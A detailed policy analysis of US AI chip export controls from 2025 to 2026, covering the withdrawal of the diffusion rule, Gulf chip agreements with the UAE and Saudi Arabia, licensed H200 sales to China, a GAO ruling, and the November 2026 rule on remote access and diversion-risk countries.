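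Defenders of the rule replied that the existing system was slower. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that G42, an Emirati AI company, negotiated for months before the United States licensed its chips. In the process, G42 sold its investments in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. Under the rule, one approval could have replaced many separate licenses. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that if the administration instead made a deal with each country, it would face thousands of licensing decisions without enough officials to handle them.

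Glueck wanted 90 days for consultation, whereas Anthropic argued that any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. Anthropic's best evidence was that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The orders are strong evidence that buyers react to expected controls, but those firms were ordering a chip they could still buy legally, not getting H100s through third countries.

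Companies never had to meet the conditions, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost or how quickly officials would have processed applications. There is better evidence that BIS was short of money. CNAS put the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement at $55 million, and estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Microsoft, Anthropic and CNAS disagreed about the caps, but all three wanted BIS to have more resources. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

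## May 2025 and after: why the rule was dropped and which deals replaced it

President Trump took office five days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule, and his officials had until 15 May 2025 to change it, drop it or let it take effect. For months they suggested they wanted a "stronger but simpler" version, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) at the end of April. One idea was to lower the limit for unlicensed small orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500, so more buyers would need a license.

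In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the deadline. Their letter appears in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a release from Senator Roger Wicker's office. The senators repeated the industry's warning that second-tier buyers would turn to cheap Chinese chips, and objected to Israel's place in that tier. They also wrongly told Lutnick that only first-tier countries would have access to American technology, when second-tier countries could buy chips up to their caps.

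On 30 April, Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin made a similar request in a letter that McCormick's office (2025) published. They feared that the United States would lose its lead again, as they thought it had in 5G mobile network technology. They added that chip companies use revenue from foreign sales to pay for their next designs.

By then officials were considering a worldwide license requirement without tiers, combined with agreements between governments. Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. The rule left little to negotiate, since a second-tier government could at most double its cap and first-tier countries had nothing to ask for.

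On 8 May, Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the administration would not enforce the rule. Officials were drafting a replacement that would probably rely on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They also planned to restrict sales to countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand, but BIS did not impose those restrictions until November 2026.

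### The announcement of 13 May

Two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the rule. Trump began a tour of the Gulf in Saudi Arabia the same day. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to withdraw it formally and a replacement later, but set no date for either. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It did not estimate the cost to companies or name the countries.

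BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. The documents, summarized by the law firm Steptoe, explained how BIS would apply controls that predated the diffusion rule.

One document warned against using certain advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models. BIS presumed that the chips' makers had broken US export controls by using American technology without permission. Anyone who bought, used or stored such a chip, anywhere in the world, risked a penalty. Opponents of the diffusion rule had warned that buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers, and this guidance made switching riskier.

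Another document covered training AI models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries. A supplier might need a license if it knew that its chips or services would support training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS counted awareness that this was highly likely as knowledge. It also said it might blacklist foreign companies that helped with such training, even if they had broken no US rule. The remaining document listed eleven warning signs of smuggling and the checks sellers should make on new customers and data centers.

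None of this guidance limited how many chips a country could have, so buyers in Poland and Malaysia could keep ordering as many as they could afford. Buyers in the Gulf still needed a license for every large purchase, as they had since 2023, which gave their governments a strong reason to negotiate.

### Weighing the explanations

In writing, BIS justified dropping the rule by citing the burden on companies and the damage to alliances. The burden was a common complaint, but it does not fully explain why officials abandoned the tiers. They had considered a stricter limit on small orders, which would have added paperwork, and Bloomberg Law pointed out that separate agreements could leave companies with dozens of different policies to follow.

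Polish, Baltic and EU officials had given the administration good evidence that the rule was damaging alliances. But BIS could have satisfied them by adding their countries to the first tier, a much smaller change than dropping the rule. Dropping it did help these allies, because without the caps they needed no agreement with the United States. The administration negotiated its first large chip deals with Gulf states rather than with these allies.

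Nvidia had publicly lobbied for complete repeal, but its effect on the decision is an inference. In April the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, which cost the company $5.5 billion in writedowns, so officials did not simply do what Nvidia wanted. But David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared the industry's view of the competition. He wrote in May that China was catching up fast and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win.

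The evidence that officials preferred to bargain country by country comes mainly from unnamed sources, Lutnick's remark in March and the agreements that followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had said that a replacement could emphasize controlling the technology, promoting American exports, or gaining leverage over other governments. A government seeking leverage would want to keep the power to refuse chips and decide case by case when to use it. The administration took this approach with the Gulf, but gave up much of its leverage over countries that had needed a license only under the diffusion rule.

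The case for linking the decision to President Trump's Gulf visit is based on timing. Bloomberg Law had expected an announcement before the trip, and several governments in the region disliked the caps. But companies had to comply from 15 May, so officials needed to act that week whether or not Trump was travelling. Most likely, officials dropped the rule because of the deadline and complaints from industry and Congress, and their interest in bargaining shaped what they did next.

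Some critics of the diffusion rule still wanted firm general limits. In a July 2025 letter quoted on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) website, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues called the rule overly complicated and burdensome. They wanted a replacement that would keep the center of AI infrastructure in the United States and set strong security requirements for data centers abroad.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

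Microsoft had already installed more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, according to Fortune (2025). The Emirati government wanted far more, and in March 2025 its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, went to Washington to ask for easier access. During the visit, the UAE, whose annual economic output is about $540 billion, pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

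On 13 May, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati AI company that had given up its Chinese investments to work with Microsoft, and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The figures came from people familiar with the talks, who said the terms could still change.

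Trump was in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the day companies would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) announced commercial agreements worth more than $200 billion. The two governments also agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. The Commerce Department said G42 would build it and operate it in partnership with several US companies. Work would begin with a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

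The agreement reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, Economy Middle East reported. Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, estimated that the full site could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with US regulations and to prevent diversion of American technology. Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers, according to the Arab Times.

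BIS did not issue the first chip licenses under the agreement until October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). Those licenses covered American companies' data centers and excluded G42 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*).

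In November, Microsoft announced that it had licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, less than a third of an H100's, so the licenses covered about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft planned to use much newer GB300s, about 5,000 of which would provide the same processing performance.

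G42 got its own approval later that month. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The wording suggests 35,000 each, though it could mean a shared total. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the announcement did not include them, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies.

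The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived but did not say how many, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He presumably meant chips for the UAE's own projects, since Microsoft had been operating chips there for some time. The UAE Embassy expects the first 500 megawatts of the campus to start operating in 2026 (*The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*).

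The administration also wanted to see how the chips were used. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to a shared monitoring system. He said the system could assure US officials that nobody was gaining improper access to the company's clusters in the UAE.

In July 2026, BIS went beyond individual licenses with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register, which allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a license. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a license unless BIS approves them, and the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies. BIS also said it would look favorably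 on applications involving MGX, an Emirati company.

BIS based the change partly on the UAE's progress in controlling exports. It also cited Emirati help in the US war with Iran, large investments in the United States and the UAE's role as a trading hub. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connected the decision to US strategy toward Iran, while The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* called it a reward. A year earlier, the published agreement had centered on technology and investment.

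The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply for a new approval. BIS did not say what becoming a US company would involve. A company's nationality was also central to the diffusion rule, but that rule included no such way to change it.

### Saudi Arabia gets a smaller opening

Saudi Arabia also reached an AI agreement with the United States during Trump's tour. According to SemiAnalysis, Humain planned to install 500 megawatts of Nvidia equipment over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, and another 500 megawatts from AMD. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain.

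The Commerce Department gave its approval hours later. Even if all 35,000 GB300s went to Humain, they would be less than 6% of the chips it wanted. The company received a first shipment in late 2025, according to Arabian Business' *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*.

In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a program to install about 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts, with most of the work due from mid-2027. Hancock (2026) reported this in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, shortly after Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the Gulf deals would survive because they rested on agreements between governments. But members of Congress were using the upheaval at Nvidia to press for new laws on chip exports.

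| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised or planned | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027, under the draft of May 2025 | 600,000 Nvidia chips, under Humain's plan of November 2025 |
| Licensed | Microsoft: 60,400 A100-equivalents; G42: up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents; no license needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
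| Delivered | First batch under the agreement announced in May 2026 | First shipment in late 2025 |

Governments and companies discussed much larger quantities than BIS is known to have licensed, and neither the UAE's nor Saudi Arabia's first announcement of a delivery included a number. The July 2026 rule puts the UAE in a considerably better position than Saudi Arabia, because approved buyers in the UAE no longer need a license for each purchase.

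### What G42 could have bought under the diffusion rule

Under the rule that the agreement replaced, G42 would have shared the UAE's allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents with every other buyer in the country if it had relied on ordinary licenses. It could have had up to 320,000 by 2027 if it had been approved as a national validated end user.

The draft agreement would have given G42 a fifth of 500,000 chips each year for three years, or 300,000 chips. If all of them were GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, they would equal about 1.14 million H100s:

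300,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,140,000

Hawkins and colleagues reported that the draft agreement would have given G42 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around four times what the diffusion rule would have let it buy. That comparison makes sense only if they used the rule's limit for an approved company. The draft agreement would have given G42 at least 20 times the national allocation.

G42's initial approval was less generous. It allowed the company 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents, if the company did not have to share them.

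| Date | Diffusion rule limit for G42, if approved (H100-equivalents) | G42's position under the agreement |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2025 | 100,000 | License for up to 133,000 |
| May 2026 | 170,000 | Same license; the UAE announces a first delivery |
| November 2026 | 270,000 | No license needed |
| End of 2027 | 320,000 | 1 million to 1.5 million under the 2025 draft, if G42 keeps or renews its exemption |

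In late 2025, G42 could buy about a third more than the diffusion rule would have allowed. By the time the first delivery became public, its license covered less than the rule's limit for that quarter. Its position did not become clearly better until July 2026. This comparison assumes that BIS would have approved G42 under the diffusion rule, which was uncertain. The company would have had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese equipment, and some Pentagon officials doubted that it had fully separated from China.

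The difference is larger for American companies in the UAE. The draft agreement gave them 400,000 chips a year, or 1.2 million over three years. If these were GB300s, they would equal about 4.5 million H100s. Under the diffusion rule, each approved company could have put only 7% of its computing power in the UAE, so together they would have needed about 65 million H100-equivalents worldwide:

4,550,000 ÷ 0.07 = 65,000,000

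That is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026. The diffusion rule would therefore have prevented a concentration of American computing power that the administration later welcomed.

The agreement also made the first licenses depend on matching investment in the United States, which the diffusion rule would not have required of the UAE. Under the rule, BIS would have expected security assurances from the Emirati government and set 19 published conditions for G42. Only the outline of the agreement's security terms was public. Another government could have estimated the cost of compliance from the rule's conditions, but not from what was public about the Gulf deals.

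### A program for other countries

The administration also created a way to export AI technology to countries without their own agreement. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that established the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose a complete package for a particular country or region, including chips, data center equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can seek federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. They must still comply with export controls, including any license requirements.

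The program is meant to increase sales. It entitles no country to chips and sets no cap. Because companies choose which markets to propose, the program may favor governments that can pay for large projects.

Helberg led a related diplomatic effort called Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. Members sign a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore were among the first to join, and Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE had been in the diffusion rule's second tier. Membership may give a government better access to the officials who decide on exports, but the declaration does not guarantee members any quantity of chips. The UAE's approved buyers still needed licenses until the July 2026 rule exempted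 them.

### H200s for China

The administration also opened sales to China, the main country the diffusion rule was meant to keep from getting advanced chips. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow approved customers there to buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

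To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. With a TPP of about 15,800, roughly the same as the H100's, the H200 qualifies, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

BIS attached conditions intended to protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for the United States. Shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. That would be ten times the number of licensed chips that the diffusion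 rule allowed Poland or India over three years.

Other conditions concern security. The buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who are owned by companies from those places. An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

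The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25%. Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, and the law firm Baker McKenzie described the proclamation and the BIS rule as jointly carrying out his December announcement. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the United States and incur the tariff before it can go to China. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, which may be why the administration used an import tariff.

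BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai, where US officials would struggle to inspect them, than for one in Malaysia. The Chinese government, by contrast, wanted Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

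## May 2025 to November 2026: the unenforced rule, its repeal and a new country list

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would drop the diffusion rule, but the rule remained law. A published rule amends the Code of Federal Regulations, and the text normally stays there until the agency publishes another rule to remove it, which BIS did not do for eighteen months. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish data center without a license in early 2026 would therefore have broken the regulations as written, although BIS had told its staff not to act on such violations.

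Agencies routinely choose which violations to prioritize, but BIS had gone further by suspending an entire rule for everyone it covered. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Congress should have had a chance to review.

### The Accountability Office decision

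The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it under special procedures. The Commerce Department had not submitted the May 2025 announcement, which it did not consider a rule.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) considered the planned rescission separately from the other part of the announcement. Commerce had written on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but had used the word "initiated" in a PDF dated one day earlier. In January 2026, it told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the diffusion rule remained in the regulations. GAO knew of no further steps, so it concluded that the planned rescission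 was not yet a final action it could review.

The order not to enforce the rule was already complete. Under the act, a rule is broadly an agency statement that applies generally, has future effect and carries out policy. GAO found that the order met this definition because it covered every company subject to the diffusion rule, applied from then on and reversed the previous administration's policy. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress.

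Commerce had argued that the order was not final under a test that courts use. An action is final under that test only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. GAO answered that the test determines when someone can sue an agency, whereas the act concerns Congress's oversight. GAO also noted that Commerce had not asked for comments on the order or named any later step at which it might reconsider.

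Commerce also argued that it was merely using its discretion over enforcement. It cited two earlier GAO decisions on immigration, one about a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal entry and one about ending a program that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that in both cases immigration law still determined people's rights and obligations. It made the same point about a year of leniency for student loan borrowers, who still owed their payments and interest. The order on the diffusion rule, by contrast, suspended the licensing and reporting requirements themselves, along with the new license exceptions.

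GAO found a closer parallel in a January 2026 case in which the credit union regulator used a press statement to end a requirement to report income from overdraft fees. GAO also cited Commerce's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which suggested that the order did more than direct the department's staff.

GAO cannot force an agency to comply with the act. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May, which the Senate has treated in other cases as starting the period for a disapproval resolution. But a resolution would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. By canceling the order, it would also have revived a rule that members of both parties disliked, including Warren, who had called it overly complicated.

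### What exporters risked

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule because it was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A shipment made in June 2026 could lead to a penalty as late as June 2031, more than two years after the end of President Trump's term. A company could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement, but a later administration or a court might not accept this.

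The risk could also extend beyond the exporter. Pillsbury pointed to complications under General Prohibition 10, which bars people from buying, financing, moving or servicing an item if they know that someone exported it in violation of the rules. A bank or a maintenance company might therefore have had to ask whether a data center's chips had arrived lawfully. Most companies probably thought the risk was small while BIS was openly encouraging the trade, but without a formal repeal they still had to assess it for each transaction.

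### The draft that the department withdrew

The administration had already tried once to replace the rule. Commerce sent a draft to other agencies, and on 26 February 2026 the draft appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations, under the label "AI Action Plan Implementation". According to press accounts, it set licensing tiers by the size of the cluster a buyer wanted to build and might have required large buyers to invest in the United States.

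A system based on cluster size would have avoided the diffusion rule's most unpopular feature, the public ranking of countries. Small buyers in Portugal and Spain, for example, would have been in the same tier. But the investment demand would have extended the kind of deal the United Arab Emirates accepted in 2025 to other countries. Gulf states could afford such a deal much more easily than most governments or companies that wanted a large cluster.

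Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March in a brief posting on the same website and offered no replacement, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, which summarises a Reuters report. Ten months after dropping the diffusion rule, BIS had not formally repealed it or settled on a successor.

### Chinese companies' units abroad

The delay also caused confusion about the 2023 ownership test, which required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere. Chinese companies still reportedly acquired advanced Nvidia chips through units in other countries, and there was concern that these included chips from the Blackwell generation, such as the B200 and GB300.

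On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that overseas subsidiaries of companies from China and other embargoed countries still needed a license. The agency acknowledged receiving questions about whether it still enforced the requirement, according to The Blaze, a conservative American news outlet.

Officials disagreed over whether there had been a gap in the 2023 requirement. BIS maintained that it had never lapsed, but it had arguably become unclear. The diffusion rule had replaced BIS's narrower license requirements for the most powerful chips with a worldwide one, which BIS then said it would not enforce. A seller might have concluded that no enforceable requirement still covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. Morrison Foerster later described a lack of clarity since May 2025 about parts of the diffusion rule that had reinforced earlier guidance.

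This argument shows how an unrepealed rule could weaken controls that the administration wanted to keep, but not that any particular purchase was lawful. A seller who read the May 2025 announcement as an end to all controls on Chinese buyers would have taken a large risk, since BIS had issued stricter guidance on China the same day. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization, told Congress that US chip controls suffered from "policy and enforcement drift", although the administration's declared policy was still to keep Blackwells out of China.

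The guidance covered only chips sold to Chinese companies. The same companies could still rent chips that someone else owned.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and published on 19 November. The new rule took effect on publication, with comments due by 19 January 2027. It had no grace period like the diffusion rule's four months, apart from limited relief for some shipments already in transit and a 90-day deadline for some existing data centers.

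The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the announcement (*News and Updates*, 2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This statement was unusual for the agency responsible for export controls, and it suggests that the White House and the Treasury, rather than BIS, had taken charge of the policy.

The rule removed the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and several license exceptions. The country allocations had depended on that requirement. The rule also deleted 4E091, the classification for the weights of the most capable closed models. BIS restored the pre-2025 license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

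Two parts of the diffusion rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies outside embargoed countries can still use the exception for chips they are developing, producing or storing. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so it can require licenses for another country without first extending its jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

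The rule's main new control concerns remote access. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That position created the loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

BIS has not reversed that position altogether. Instead, it controls the chips that make the service possible. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is a total TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s:

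12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A cluster of 760 H100s is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary second-tier company buy each year without a license. The equivalent in newer chips is about 200 GB300s. The H100 cluster uses just under one megawatt, and ByteDance was expected to lease more than 600 times that much capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

Operators cannot avoid the control by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. A change in use can also require a license, even if the chips do not move. For example, a data center that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a license to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Suppliers and operators must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

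Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each user, are exempt. BIS judged that these did not pose the same security threat. ByteDance might therefore be able to use rented chips abroad for TikTok's video feed, but the data center would need a license before ByteDance could train an AI model above the threshold there. Similar chips can do both jobs, so an operator may struggle to confirm that a customer is staying within the exemption.

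BIS will review license applications for these data centers case by case. In January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' own data centers outside China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a cluster in Malaysia than of owning one there, since a separate owner could in principle cut off the company's access.

Data centers that were already renting out this much computing power must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions in which BIS said that cloud computing fell outside the regulations.

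BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories and the companies that package chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS gave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is based in certain countries or has an owner there. TSMC's illicit production for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 had shown how much computing power China could gain by ordering chips from foreign factories.

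### Licenses for five more countries

BIS separately required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the final user. It said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five had been in the diffusion rule's second tier.

The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier files the required reports. For example, Microsoft can receive chips for a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, without a license, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. Japanese and German companies also need one, although both countries were in the first tier in 2025. An American company still needs a license if its data center will rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

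The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS's summary of the rule includes no numerical test for adding a country, so a government outside the list has little way to calculate how close it is to joining.

BIS also said that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It listed possible consequences:

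- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

Import restrictions could harm industries unrelated to chips. A government that had ignored smuggling because it involved only a few private warehouses would now have to consider its wider trade with the United States. BIS did not say how much enforcement it expected or what counted as tolerating evasion.

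### Responses in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

Malaysia, which had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, had the most to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor how data centers used advanced chips. The next day, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers were on hold, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The rule had not yet appeared, so lenders were reacting to the prospect of controls and to smuggling investigations.

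On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the rule. He said it would give investors clear direction, but he wanted American officials to clarify how licensing and services to third parties would work. Malaysia would then inform all 117 approved data center projects. He also said nobody had given Malaysia evidence that tenants had illegally reexported chips, and he asked for shipping manifests, saying, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).

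The Malaysian government was already investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. US authorities were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls, which Megaspeed denied. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported on 24 November that officials were also preparing an advisory for data center operators. The New York Times had reported that another company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor. The remote access control covers this type of arrangement.

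Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) described a risk to projects that relied on Chinese demand for AI. The total does not show how much investment was at risk, because American cloud companies are also building in Malaysia and do not need the new country license.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had raised this with President Trump in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

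Anwar said the American condition would allow chips that US companies make in Malaysia to be exported only to the United States. That does not match the new license requirement, which mainly concerns chips sent to Malaysia. He may have been combining the rule with wider trade talks, since he also mentioned existing agreements. BIS does not need Malaysia's consent to require licenses, so his refusal cannot exempt a Chinese-owned data center. It could still affect how much help Malaysia gives American investigators.

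Singapore responded more cautiously. Two ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. She also said Singapore would not condone companies using it to break foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

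The two governments had already disagreed over enforcement. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that Singapore was conducting its own investigation of Megaspeed. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. If so, a country can be listed for diversion risk while struggling to get the evidence it needs to reduce that risk. According to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026), the two countries had agreed by 18 November to follow up on arrangements for continued access, but they had not announced an exemption.

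Brazil was the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). It faced a license requirement, not an embargo (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*). On 17 November, President Lula's government was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The requirement could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centers encouraged by Redata, a federal incentive program.

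BIS did not explain why it had grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggested that the most likely reason was a data center project linked to TikTok at the port of Pecém, in northeastern Brazil. If so, the recommender exemption might not help much, because BIS described it as part of the remote access control. A Brazilian owner would still need a country license for the chips.

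### The 2025 tiers and the 2026 list

The 2026 rule names the countries that need more control and leaves most others alone, whereas the diffusion rule started from a worldwide license requirement. This is a large improvement for Poland, Portugal, the Baltic states, Switzerland, India and Israel, because their companies can buy chips without a license or a national cap unless they plan to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

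| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | All; about 120 in the capped second tier | Five named countries, in addition to older country groups |
| Stated criteria | Measures against diversion and a suitable AI "ecosystem" for the first tier | Higher-than-normal risk of diversion |
| National cap | About 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years in each second-tier country | None |
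| Favored companies | Those based in the United States and 18 partners | Those based in the United States |
| Remote use by Chinese companies | Limits on training the most advanced closed models at approved data centers | License needed above about 760 H100-equivalents |
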